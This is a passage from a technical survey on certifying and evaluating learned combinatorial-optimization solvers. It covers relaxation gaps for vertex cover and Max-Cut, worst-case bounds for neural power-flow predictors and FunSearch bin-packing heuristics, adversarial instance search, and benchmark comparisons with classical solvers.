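This effect can be large, as in a complete graph of 100 vertices, where an edge joins every pair and every weight is 1. A cover can leave out only one vertex, since the edge between two omitted vertices would be uncovered, so the best cover has 99. Setting every variable to ½ satisfies the linear relaxation with a total of 50, so no fair prices can total more than 50. Setting every price to 1/99 reaches that total. Even the optimal cover is therefore certified only to a factor of 99/50 = 1.98, barely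 better than the factor of 2 for the useless cover that contains all 100 vertices. A hybrid solver with any tolerance below 98 percent would fall back even if its learned solver found the optimal cover.

Singh (2019), in *Integrality Gap of the Vertex Cover Linear Programming Relaxation*, proves exactly how large the factor can become for a given graph. With the least favourable weights, the best cover weighs

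2 − 2/χ

times the relaxed optimum, where χ is the fractional chromatic number. This is a version of the number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours, in which a vertex may be part one colour and part another. For a bipartite graph χ is 2, so the relaxation is exact. For a triangle it is 3, which gives 4/3, and for the complete graph on 100 vertices it is 100, which gives 1.98.

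A stronger relaxation can give a tighter bound. For the complete graph, the Lovász theta function, a semidefinite bound, proves that every cover has at least 99 vertices. Networks can also predict multipliers for Lagrangian relaxations, which remove only the difficult constraints and keep the others. In *Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2023), a graph neural network closed up to 85 percent of the gap between the ordinary relaxation and the best Lagrangian bound on two standard problems. Any multipliers give a valid bound here too, provided the program solves the relaxed problem exactly or bounds it correctly.

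Larger linear programs don't remove the problem for vertex cover in general. *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover within a Factor 2-ε* (2015) proves that, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-size linear relaxation approximates vertex cover within a factor of 2-ε on all graphs, even if P = NP.

Semidefinite relaxations have gaps too. In a graph made of 100 separate rings of five vertices, the best cut has 400 of the 500 edges, but the optimum of the Goemans-Williamson relaxation is about 452. A network that finds the best cut and the best dual values for this relaxation can still certify only a ratio of 0.884.

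### What no fast method can certify

The hardness results for finding good solutions also limit certificates. Suppose a polynomial-time program computes, for every graph, a lower bound L on the weight of the best cover that is at least 1/1.9 of that weight, without necessarily finding a cover. The earlier reduction turns satisfiable formulas into graphs with a cover of at most 1,000 vertices, and unsatisfiable ones into graphs where every cover has at least 1,950. L is therefore at most 1,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1,950/1.9, or about 1,026, if it isn't, so comparing L with 1,000 would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

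OpenAI's October 2026 hardness proofs give such reductions for every fixed factor below 2, without assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. So unless P = NP, for each of these factors, any fast method will fail on some graphs to certify even an optimal cover to within that factor. For Max-Cut, the same proofs rule out every fixed ratio above 0.878. These limits also apply to networks that predict dual values, as long as the same weights are used for graphs of every size.

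More computing time per instance may not help if the certificate must be short. A quickly checkable proof that L is at least 1,026 would also be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If NP ≠ coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no such proof, so some graphs have no short certificate of this quality. Branch and bound proves optimality on every graph, but its proof is the whole search, which may be exponentially long.

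### Random regular graphs

The graphs in these arguments encode logical formulas, but *Computational hardness of detecting graph lifts and certifying lift-monotone properties* (Kunisky and Yu, 2024) gives evidence that there is also a limit on how tightly typical graphs can be certified. The paper studies random d-regular graphs, in which every vertex has d neighbours. In almost all large graphs of this kind, the best cut contains nearly the same fraction of the edges. A certifier can't just output that fraction, because its bound must also be true for the rare graphs with larger cuts.

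Kunisky and Yu construct a graph with an unusually large cut that is meant to look like a typical random graph. They start with a small d-regular graph H that has such a cut and replace each vertex with many copies. For each edge of H, they pair up the copies of its two ends at random. Any cut of H extends to the copies and contains the same fraction of the edges, so a valid certifier must output at least that fraction. Kunisky and Yu conjecture that if H is a Ramanujan graph, meaning that its eigenvalues are as close as possible to those of a large random graph, then no fast algorithm can distinguish the enlarged graph, with a few edges changed, from a random one. If so, a fast certifier would have to output about the same large value on random graphs. They support the conjecture by proving that a broad family of semidefinite programs cannot distinguish the two.

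Under this conjecture, every Ramanujan graph with a large cut gives a hardness result. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* used AlphaEvolve to search for such graphs. Computing the best cut of each candidate would have been too slow, so AlphaEvolve searched for a graph and a cut together, since a given pair is easy to check. It found graphs with up to 163 vertices, whereas those of Kunisky and Yu had at most 12. The paper also improved the bounds that fast methods can certify by extending a classical argument based on eigenvalues. The table gives the results as a fraction of the edges for Max-Cut and of the vertices for independent set.

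| Problem | Neighbours per vertex | No fast method certifies less than (if the conjecture holds) | A fast method certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 3 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Max-Cut | 4 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Independent set | 3 | 0.472 | 0.476 |
| Independent set | 4 | 0.453 | 0.457 |

Three of the four hardness values are new. For Max-Cut with three neighbours, AlphaEvolve only matched the earlier value. The remaining differences are less than 0.01, so if the conjecture is true, better training could improve certificates for these graphs only slightly.

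The independent set results also apply to vertex cover, because the vertices outside an independent set form a cover. On a large random graph with three neighbours per vertex, the eigenvalue method proves that every cover contains at least 52.4 percent of the vertices, while the linear relaxation proves only 50 percent. A cover with 56 percent of the vertices is therefore certified to be within a factor of 1.07 of optimal by the eigenvalue method, and within 1.12 by the linear relaxation. If the conjecture holds, no fast method can certify a factor below about 1.06, even for an optimal cover.

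Certification works better for some other random problems. *Certifiable Near-Optimality* (2026) gives an algorithm for random constraint satisfaction problems that returns an assignment and a proof that it is nearly optimal. The algorithm works whether the source produces mostly satisfiable or mostly unsatisfiable instances.

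## Proving a worst-case bound for a finished solver

A certificate covers one solution, so a user needs a new one for every instance. But a learned solver is a fixed program once training ends, so one can try to bound its error on many instances in advance. For a small neural network, an exact solver can compute the largest error over a limited range of inputs. If the learned solver is a short program written by a language model, a person can sometimes prove a bound from the code, and such a bound can hold for instances of every size.

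### Encoding a trained network as constraints

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) computed worst-case errors for neural networks that solve a linear version of power dispatch. Each network takes the demand at every node of a grid as input and predicts the output of all generators but one. The last generator makes up the difference between supply and demand. The resulting dispatch can exceed the limits of a generator or a line, and it can cost more than necessary.

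The networks have 150 neurons in three layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs z = max(y, 0). The sum is linear but the maximum is not. A variable b that must be 0 or 1 gets around this:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ U·b, z ≤ y − L·(1 − b)

Here L is a negative number below every value y can take, and U is a positive number above every such value. If b is 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal y. If b is 0, the first and third force z to be 0.

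Writing these constraints for every neuron makes the network part of a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The demands are also variables, each between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The program maximizes the amount by which the prediction exceeds a limit, so its optimum is the largest violation that any demands in this region can cause. If the mixed-integer solver stops early, its upper bound is still valid, though it may be too high.

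To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed b for every neuron that was always on, or always off, in their 100,000 sample instances. This removed more than half of the b variables but weakens the proof. If one of those neurons changes state somewhere between the samples, the program no longer describes the network there and can miss the worst violation.

Computing the largest extra cost also requires the optimal cost, which changes with the demands. Venzke and colleagues added constraints that only an optimal dispatch satisfies. A simpler program would give the same answer by choosing the demands and a valid dispatch together to maximize the cost of the network's dispatch minus the cost of the other. The maximum uses the cheapest valid dispatch because that makes the difference largest.

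### Average and worst-case errors on power grids

The table shows by how many megawatts the predictions exceeded generator limits, averaged over five trained networks for each grid.

| Nodes in the grid | Maximum total demand | Mean violation in tests | Worst in 100,000 samples | Worst in the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
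| 300 | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the grid with 118 nodes, the worst violation is nearly a quarter of the maximum total demand and more than 100 times the mean. It is almost seven times the largest violation found in 100,000 random samples. The worst cases lie at the edge of the region, and random samples rarely put many demands at their limits at once. For line limits on a grid with 57 nodes, the calculation showed that no demands in the region cause a violation, which no test could establish.

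The extra cost was much smaller. On the 118-node grid it was close to zero on average and at most 1.6 percent of the cost at full demand. A dispatch can cost less because it breaks the limits, so this figure is of little use without the violations.

Computing the worst violations took about five minutes per network on a laptop, most of it spent tightening L and U. The cost calculation, which Venzke and colleagues ran together with one for the largest error in a generator's output, took about 26 minutes for 118 nodes and did not finish within three hours for 162 or 300 nodes.

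A developer can reduce the worst case by training on a wider range of inputs than the solver will face in use. On three of the grids, narrowing the range of each demand from 60–100 percent to 68–92 percent cut every worst-case figure by more than 80 percent. Using the grid's physical equations in training can also help. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) reports smaller worst-case violations with this method than with conventional networks.

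Each of these results covers one set of weights, one grid and one region of demands. Retraining the network or adding a power line requires a new calculation.

The same method could in principle bound the approximation ratio of a vertex cover network on graphs with n vertices. The program would maximize the weight of the network's cover minus 2·w(C) over all graphs of that size and all their covers C. If the maximum is at most zero, the network's cover never weighs more than twice the minimum on those graphs. Besides the variables for the neurons, the program needs one for each possible edge, which means 120 for 16 vertices and 499,500 for 1,000. No finite number of such programs can prove the bound for graphs of every size.

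### Bin packing heuristics written by a language model

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, produces solvers that are ordinary programs. A language model writes variations of a program, an evaluator runs them on sample instances, and the best programs go back to the model as examples. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to online bin packing, among other problems, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the solver must immediately put each into a bin with enough room for it. The goal is to use as few bins as possible.

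Two simple classical rules, first fit and best fit, do well. First fit puts each item into the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it into the fullest such bin. FunSearch kept this structure and evolved only the function that scores the bins. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared the results. The table gives the mean percentage of bins used in excess of a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity. Item sizes were uniformly distributed in two standard test sets, OR1 and OR4, and followed a Weibull distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped here, in the other two sets.

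| Heuristic | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 1,000 items | Weibull, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 5.14 | 4.31 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 4.63 | 4.00 |
| FunSearch, evolved on uniform sizes | 5.30 | 2.47 | – | – |
| FunSearch, evolved on Weibull sizes | – | – | 3.66 | 0.37 |

These gains are large, but they depend on the distribution. Sim and colleagues then ran the heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets. Best fit came first, with a mean excess of 5.85 percent, and the heuristic evolved on uniform sizes came second. The heuristic evolved on Weibull sizes came last, with a mean excess of 113.21 percent.

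Best fit also has a worst-case guarantee. Dósa and Sgall proved in 2014 that it never uses more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins (recounted in Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, *The Art of Being Difficult*, 2026). The benchmark averages show that the Weibull heuristic does not have this guarantee. It used 2.13 times the lower bound on average, and best fit used 1.06 times. If the heuristic had never used more than twice as many bins as best fit, its average could not have exceeded 2.12. So on at least one instance it used more than twice as many bins as best fit, and therefore more than twice the optimal number.

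### A bound from reading the code

The heuristic evolved on uniform sizes, known as c12, is a list of if-statements. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what it does with bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100:

1. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some open bin, c12 puts it into such a bin, preferring a tighter fit.
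2. Otherwise, c12 puts it into the first open bin where more than 21 units would stay free.
3. If there is no such bin either, c12 opens a new one.

c12 never leaves between 8 and 21 units free in a bin. No item is smaller than 20, so space of that size would almost always go to waste. Waiting for an item that fits more tightly is better, but only if enough items follow. With fewer than 90 items, best fit used fewer bins on average.

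This description is enough to prove a worst-case bound. Suppose c12 opens a new bin for an item of size s. No earlier bin could take the item and keep more than 21 units free, so each of them already holds at least 129 − s. The new bin holds at least s, so any two bins together hold at least 129 units. If c12 uses two or more bins, they therefore hold at least 64.5 units on average. No packing can put more than 150 units into a bin, so

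bins used ≤ (150/64.5)·OPT ≈ 2.33·OPT

The bound holds for any number of items in any order, which no set of test instances could show.

This bound is also close to the best possible. If six items of size 20 arrive, followed by twelve of size 65, the first six share a bin and leave 30 units free. c12 then gives each of the twelve its own bin, because putting two in the same bin would leave 20 units free. It uses 13 bins in all. Six would be enough, because two items of size 65 and one of size 20 fill a bin exactly. The worst ratio of c12 on items of these sizes is therefore between 2.17 and 2.33. The search found a heuristic that does better than best fit on average for uniformly distributed sizes but has a worse guarantee.

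Herrmann and Pallez propose a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds in place of 7 and 21. With thresholds of 5 and 24, it used 0.71 percent fewer bins than c12 on average. They write that with few items the rule can use up to c/(c − b) times the optimal number of bins, where c is the capacity and b the larger threshold. This bound is 1.19 here, but they derive it from a single type of bad instance. The rule also uses 13 bins for the 18 items above, which is 2.17 times the optimal number.

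The Weibull heuristic is just as short but much harder to analyse, because its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out how it behaves. They found that it usually opens a new bin when the emptiest open bin would have less than about 20 units left, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They also found that the heuristic's behaviour differs noticeably from this description, so a proof based on the description would not apply to the heuristic.

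### Automated searches for adversarial instances

Software can search for adversarial instances like these 18 items. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) built one such tool, MetaOpt, in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. The user describes a heuristic and an optimal method as optimization problems or sets of constraints. MetaOpt combines the two into a single optimization problem, much as Venzke and colleagues did for networks, and a solver looks for the input with the largest gap between their results.

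They applied it to a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic between its data centres. The rule sends every small demand along its shortest path and then optimizes the routes of the large ones. Suppose 50 units must travel from node 1 to node 3, and the shortest path runs through node 2. A demand of 100 units would fill the link from 1 to 2, and another of 100 would fill the link from 2 to 3. The small demand takes half of each link, leaving 50 units for each large demand, so the network delivers 150 units in total. Sending the small demand by a longer route would allow all 250.

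On a large real network, MetaOpt found demands for which the rule fell short of the optimum by 33.9 percent of the network's total capacity. Namyar and colleagues used such instances to identify what was wrong with the rule. When they applied it only to small demands with short paths, the gap fell by an order of magnitude. They also studied a rule that packs items with two dimensions, such as memory and processor time, into bins. The instances MetaOpt found for it led them to a proof that its approximation ratio is at least 2, even when the optimal number of bins is small.

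Language models can search for adversarial instances too. Nikoleit and colleagues used FunSearch to write programs that output instances, and scored each program by how badly a given heuristic did. They then simplified the best programs by hand and proved results about them. One of their instances targets best fit when items arrive in random order. It has six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7, with bins of capacity 1. The optimum is two full bins, one for each size. In all but about 0.5 percent of orders, best fit mixes the sizes in the first bin. That bin then cannot be full, so best fit needs a third. Larger versions of this instance show that the worst-case expected ratio is at least 1.5, up from the best previous lower bound of 1.3.

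As with attacks on neural solvers, one adversarial instance proves a lower bound on the worst ratio, but failing to find one does not prove an upper bound. Nikoleit and colleagues also studied a rounding algorithm for placing fuel canisters around a circular route to minimize the tank size a car needs to complete it. No known instance had a ratio above 2, and a researcher conjectured that none existed. On a version with several kinds of fuel, a simple local search reached 2.11, FunSearch reached 3.05, and the researchers' improved instances reached 4.65. Nobody has proved an upper bound, so the true worst ratio may be higher.

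An exhaustive search proves an upper bound for the instances it covers, as in the power grid calculations. But MetaOpt splits large problems into parts and may miss the largest gap, so the gap it reports is only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Using bad cases to design better heuristics

Developers can also feed adversarial instances back into the search for heuristics. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) scored FunSearch's programs on adversarial instead of random instances and obtained routing heuristics with a smaller worst-case loss. *RAISE* (2026) starts from ordinary bin packing instances and adds adversarial ones as the search proceeds.

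The results depend on how the search weighs the bad cases. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues tested this in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) on a program that decides which requests to admit to a graphics processor of limited capacity. Heuristics evolved for the best average result admitted 30 percent more value than a baseline that admits requests in order of arrival, but did worse than the baseline on 7.5 percent of request streams. They turned down small requests to wait for larger ones, so they admitted less value when the stream ended early. Heuristics from RAISE did worse than the baseline on 7.4 percent of streams, because RAISE also ranks programs by their mean score.

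Karimi and colleagues instead compare each heuristic H′ with the baseline H on the same streams and minimize the mean difference in cost, H′(I) − H(I), over the worst 5 percent of streams. Their heuristics gained only 12 percent on average but did worse than the baseline on fewer than 0.01 percent of streams.

This quantity also says something about the unknown optimum. Write T(X) for the mean of X over its worst 5 percent of instances. Then

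T(H′ − OPT) ≤ T(H − OPT) + T(H′ − H)

If the last term is negative, the new heuristic's largest gaps to the optimum are smaller on average than the baseline's, even though nobody has computed an optimum. Tests on about 28,000 new instances can establish this with 99 percent confidence if there is a known limit on how much worse the heuristic can be than the baseline. The method succeeded in 24 of 35 runs across seven problems.

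This kind of certificate is weaker than a proof for every instance. It applies to one distribution and bounds an average over bad cases, so individual instances can still be far worse. Even if the baseline has a proven approximation factor, the new heuristic is not guaranteed to match it.

Karimi and colleagues also tried reducing the largest gap a search could find on small instances, where computing the optimum is feasible. The improvement did not reliably carry over to large instances. On an online packing problem, the resulting heuristics did worse than the baseline on 11 percent of large instances, compared with 0.08 percent for heuristics designed with the 5 percent measure.

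### Algorithms that arrive with a proof

An AI system can also produce an algorithm together with a proof of its approximation factor. The *OpenAI Math Collection* from October 2026 lists a factor-2 approximation for shortest common superstring, the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest string that contains every string in a given list. For "cart" and "arts", that string is "carts". The best earlier factor was about 2.47, which Englert, Matsakis and Veselý obtained in 2023. The collection also lists results on the best possible approximation of k-median clustering and on the k-server problem, an online problem in which one of a few mobile servers must travel to each request.

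A user can rely more on such a factor if someone has checked the proof. The collection marks the results that have a formal proof in Lean and includes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the manuscripts in a later release as "a form of raw research data", although the faster 3-SAT algorithm in that release has a Lean proof. For the superstring algorithm, a user should look for a Lean proof or an expert's confirmation before relying on the factor of 2.

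A correct proof of this kind removes the difficulty that affects PDNAR and OptGNN. The AI system is used only to design the algorithm, and the user then runs an ordinary program. Its guarantee covers every instance, whatever the training distribution, and retraining cannot invalidate the proof. The algorithm may still do worse than a trained network on typical instances, but a user can run both and keep the shorter superstring. The combined guarantee improves from 2.47 to 2 without any change to the network.

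Unless P = NP, no such discovery can improve the best constant factor for vertex cover or Max-Cut. The gap for the metric travelling salesman problem is wide, so there is still room for an algorithm with a much better guarantee.

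## What evaluations should report

Few learned solvers come with a proof about the finished program, so most users have to judge them by published tests. Researchers disagree about how much a worst-case guarantee matters, and the answer partly determines what those tests should report.

### What a guarantee is worth

He and Vitercik are willing to give up the factor of 2 for lighter covers on common graphs. The best argument for their position is that many leading practical solvers have no useful guarantee either. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared learned solvers with the leading classical solver for each of eight problems. For four of these, including the travelling salesman problem and maximum independent set, the classical solver is a heuristic that gives no bound on its distance from the optimum. One of these heuristics, LKH-3, had a mean gap of 0.03 percent on 29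 library instances with 1,002 to 18,512 cities. Christofides's algorithm has a guarantee, but its mean gap was 11.9 percent when Mielke and colleagues tested it on instances with only 100 cities. For maximum independent set, no fast solver can guarantee a constant ratio unless P = NP.

A guarantee matters more when past results are a poor guide to future ones, because a bidder may look for inputs that make an auction solver fail or a firm may face a kind of instance nobody has tested. It also matters more when a single bad plan may cost too much. LKH-3's lack of a bound is easier to accept because researchers have run it on many kinds of instances for years. A new network has no such record, and retraining it produces a different solver. The network LEHD, for example, had a mean gap of 0.72 percent on a standard benchmark of random travelling salesman instances. When Feng and colleagues tested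 it, the mean gap was 10 percent on the library instances and 77 percent on a harder set, where it failed to return a tour for at least one instance.

As Roughgarden argues, ranking algorithms by their worst cases can mislead, but with a good guarantee users don't need to work out which inputs matter. A guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who knows little about future inputs, and least useful when the proven factor is far above the ratios solvers achieve in practice. A user with time to run both the learned solver and the approximation algorithm on the whole instance can keep the better solution and preserve the bound.

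### Exact solvers with a deadline

An exact solver has an approximation ratio of 1 on every instance, but only if the user can wait for it to finish. Concorde, the best-known exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, is usually fast on library instances. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs instances on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially.

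Concorde builds on an integer program that links each city to exactly two others and minimizes the total length. This program alone can return several separate loops instead of one tour. Subtour elimination constraints prevent this, each requiring at least two links to leave a particular set of cities. There are exponentially many such sets, so solvers add a constraint only when the current solution violates it, and on most instances they need relatively few.

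On the new instances, any collection of constraints that is not exponentially large allows a disconnected solution shorter than the best tour. When distances obey the triangle inequality, the number of constraints needed for n cities grows at least in proportion to φ^(n/2), where φ is about 1.618. For n = 100, φ^(n/2) is about 28 billion. Vercesi and Buchanan also found such instances among points in the plane.

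For these instances, the optimum of the linear relaxation is only slightly below the length of the best tour. The relaxation can be solved in polynomial time even with all its constraints, because a minimum-cut computation finds a violated constraint whenever there is one. So a user who would accept a tour 1 percent too long could certify a good tour quickly, even where proving optimality takes exponential time. Tests of exact solvers under a deadline should therefore report both the share of instances solved and the gap between the best solution and the bound when time ran out.

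### A graph network against a greedy rule

The choice of comparison can decide whether a learned solver looks good. *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presented a graph neural network that optimizes its weights afresh on each graph, so it has no training distribution. On standard Max-Cut instances, its cuts were typically within about 1 percent of the best published results. For independent set, the paper compared the network with only one classical algorithm, by Boppana and Halldórsson. That algorithm is slow, and its proven approximation ratio is weak and gets worse as graphs grow.

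*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compared the network with a greedy rule on random graphs where every vertex has three or five neighbours. The rule repeatedly picks a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours and deletes it along with those neighbours. With five neighbours per vertex, the greedy rule's independent sets were 6 percent larger than the network's. On graphs with a million vertices, the rule was more than 10,000 times faster, even though it ran on a laptop.

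They measured both methods against proven upper bounds on the size of the largest independent set. With three neighbours per vertex, simulated annealing, a standard local search, reached 98.4 percent of the bound. The optimum is about 99.0 percent of the bound, according to a calculation from statistical physics, so the graphs were too easy to show much about the network. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi recommend graphs with more than 16 neighbours per vertex, where large independent sets fall into separate clusters that are hard to search. They also argue that any new method should at least beat the greedy rule.

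*Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023), by the network's developers, argues that sparse regular graphs are unrepresentative because real networks often have hubs with many neighbours. With a different design and a higher penalty for invalid solutions, their neural network matched the greedy rule on graphs with three neighbours per vertex and came close on graphs with five.

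They also replaced the slow routine that checked the network's output for violations. The total running time then grew roughly as n^0.8 on graphs with n vertices, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule. But growth rates alone don't show which method is faster. If the greedy rule were 100 times faster at a million vertices, the network would match its speed only on graphs about 500,000 times larger.

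### Newer networks for independent set

Wu, Zhao and Arora (*Unrealized Expectations*, 2025) ran a broader comparison that avoids the objection about sparse regular graphs. They varied the size and density of random graphs and trained each learned solver on 4,000 graphs from the same source as the test graphs. For each setting, they tested the methods on eight new graphs and kept the best of 20 attempts by the greedy rule and by each learned solver. The table gives the mean size of the independent sets. ReduMIS is a leading classical heuristic that combines local search with rules for shrinking the graph. LwD and LTFT are networks that add vertices step by step, while DIFUSCO produces a whole solution at once.

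| Test graphs | Greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, average degree 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, average degree 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| RB graphs, 800–1,200 vertices | 39.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 36.2 |
| Barabási–Albert, 1,000 vertices, 150 links per new vertex | 81.5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 82.3 | – |
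| Discussion threads from Reddit | 350.7 | 350.7 | 350.7 | 343.4 | 350.7 |

ReduMIS did best or tied for best in every row. LwD was the strongest learned solver on most Erdős–Rényi graphs, but on the RB graphs its sets were 17 percent smaller than the greedy rule's. Nearly every method did equally well on the Reddit graphs, so a test on those alone would not have distinguished a good solver from a simple one.

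ReduMIS is not a substitute for the true optimum, because two other methods found slightly larger sets on average on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 100 vertices and average degree 10. The comparison also doesn't show how the solvers perform in equal time, since the classical ones had up to 24 hours on one processor thread and the learned ones had up to 96 hours on a graphics processor, including training. A user who needs an answer within a second can't tell from these results whether to choose ReduMIS or LwD. The comparison with the greedy rule is more informative because the rule is very fast.

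The Barabási–Albert row shows why it helps to test a learned solver on instances that are bad for a similar classical algorithm. The greedy rule found only about half as many vertices as ReduMIS. The gap was wider with 10,000 vertices and 1,500 links per new vertex, where the greedy rule found 67 and ReduMIS found 1,500. This is probably because the graph grows from a group of vertices with no edges between them, and later vertices link to this group so often that the greedy rule avoids its members for having many neighbours.

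LTFT failed in nearly the same way. Its developers didn't train it to copy the greedy rule, but Wu and colleagues found that it often picked a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours. On most of the denser Erdős–Rényi graphs, it did so in more than 85 percent of steps. LwD found all 150 vertices, so not every learned solver failed.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much a local search improved each solver's output. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 3,000 vertices and average degree 30, it raised DIFUSCO's mean from 413 to 443 vertices. The greedy rule found 452 without local search, and ReduMIS found 493.

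Their results also show that theoretical limits for very large graphs can be a poor guide at practical sizes. For random graphs with n vertices and average degree d, researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm finds independent sets much larger than n·ln(d)/d when n and d are very large. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, this formula gives about 461 vertices, but the greedy rule found 614 and ReduMIS found 671. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because "very large" can mean far more than 100. A proof of a related result, for example, assumes an average degree above e²⁰, or about 485 million.

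### The FrontierCO benchmark

Feng and colleagues tested 16 learned solvers, including neural networks and methods in which a language model writes a program. Each solver had up to an hour per instance on one processor core, and networks could also use a graphics processor. For a minimization problem, the gap is

gap = 1 − (best known cost / cost found)

if the solver does no better than the best known solution. A cost of twice the best known gives a gap of 50 percent, and an invalid or missing solution counts as 100 percent. The table gives mean gaps in percent on the hard instances. For the learned solvers, it shows only the best result in each group.

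| Problem | Leading classical solver | Classical | Best network | Best written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | KaMIS (heuristic) | 2.65 | 5.24 | 4.02 |
| Dominating set | Gurobi (exact) | 0.63 | 100 | 5.71 |
| Travelling salesman | LKH-3 (heuristic) | 2.89 | 21.34 | 32.00 |
| Vehicle routing | HGS (heuristic) | 6.74 | 11.35 | 6.52 |
| Facility location with capacities | Gurobi (exact) | 0.01 | 55.35 | 7.41 |
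| p-median with capacities | GB21-MH (heuristic) | 0.32 | 100 | 70.64 |
| Job scheduling | CPLEX (exact) | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Steiner tree | SCIP-Jack (exact) | 0.50 | 13.10 | 5.82 |

The classical solver came first on seven of the eight problems. On vehicle routing, a program from FunSearch beat HGS by a margin that is small for a set of ten instances. The results for written programs are probably out of date, because the programs came from o4-mini, a 2025 model far weaker than the best current ones.

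Networks came closest on job scheduling. The best one, L-RHO, typically took about a minute, while CPLEX used the full hour. That could make L-RHO useful to a factory that needs a schedule quickly, but the benchmark doesn't report how good CPLEX's schedules were after one minute. For the travelling salesman problem, Feng and colleagues did compare fast settings. On 11 library instances, LKH-3 had gaps of 0.1 to 2.3 percent and took at most five seconds each, while the network SIL had gaps of 0.8 to 11.3 percent and took about half a minute each.

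They also removed the network from two hybrid solvers to see how much it contributed. On the easier travelling salesman instances, DIFUSCO followed by a simple local search had a mean gap of 4.2 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for the local search alone. On the easier facility location instances, a network that chooses branches reduced the gap of the exact solver SCIP from 6.5 to 3.2 percent. Both networks helped, but LKH-3 and Gurobi had gaps close to zero on the same instances. On the hard facility location instances, three different branching networks had the same mean gap of 55.35 percent. This suggests that the search had barely begun when time ran out, so the networks' choices had no effect.

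A mean can also combine good solutions with failures. DIFUSCO's gaps on the 19 hard travelling salesman instances had a mean of 69.0 percent and a standard deviation of 45.6. These figures are consistent with DIFUSCO failing on 13 instances and coming within about 2 percent of the best known tour on the other six. If so, it would be far more useful on instances like those six than its mean gap would indicate.

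A lower mean can come with a much worse maximum. On the easier independent set instances, programs from a method called Self-Refine had a mean gap of 1.30 percent, compared with 1.51 percent for KaMIS. Feng and colleagues count this as a case where a language model surpassed the best classical solver. But the standard deviations were 3.89 for Self-Refine and 0.43 for KaMIS. If n gaps, none of them negative, have mean μ and standard deviation s, then

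μ + s²/μ ≤ largest gap ≤ μ + s·√(n − 1)

Because there were 36 instances, Self-Refine must have had a gap of at least 12 percent on one of them, but KaMIS never had a gap much above 4 percent. Self-Refine's programs also ran for the full hour, while KaMIS took about four minutes.

### Guidance on testing heuristics

Researchers criticized how heuristics were tested long before neural networks became common. In 1995, John Hooker argued that competitive tests show which heuristic performs better but not why, and called for controlled experiments. In his 2002 guide to experiments with algorithms, David Johnson recommended efficient implementations, reproducible results and test instances that support general conclusions. In 2022, Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo published guidelines to bring tests of learned routing solvers closer to the standards of operations research.

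*How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies three common faults in comparisons of learned and classical solvers. Many papers leave out the best classical solvers. Many also run classical solvers with default settings instead of tuning them on the instances used to train the network. The test instances are often small and of few types, such as random travelling salesman instances with at most 100 cities.

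Liu and colleagues tested three learning methods against two leading classical solvers on five types of travelling salesman instance, with 50 to 10,000 cities. The classical solvers found better tours for every type and size. But the learned solvers needed at most a tenth of the time and energy to reach the same quality on small random instances. Both learned solvers and tuned classical solvers did worse when the training instances were unlike the test instances, but the learned solvers' performance dropped more.

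### A reporting list

Three items on the list below already have support in published guidance:

1. The ratio to the optimum, or to a dual bound if the optimum is unknown. A ratio to another heuristic mixes the errors of both solvers, and the best known solution may itself be far from optimal on hard instances.
2. A comparison with strong, tuned classical solvers at equal time. Results should come with the hardware and any training time. Johnson warned that results with a time limit are hard to reproduce on another machine, so it also helps to show how solution quality improves over time.
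3. Results for other sizes and types of instance. These should be separate, since a single mean over all types can hide one on which the solver fails.

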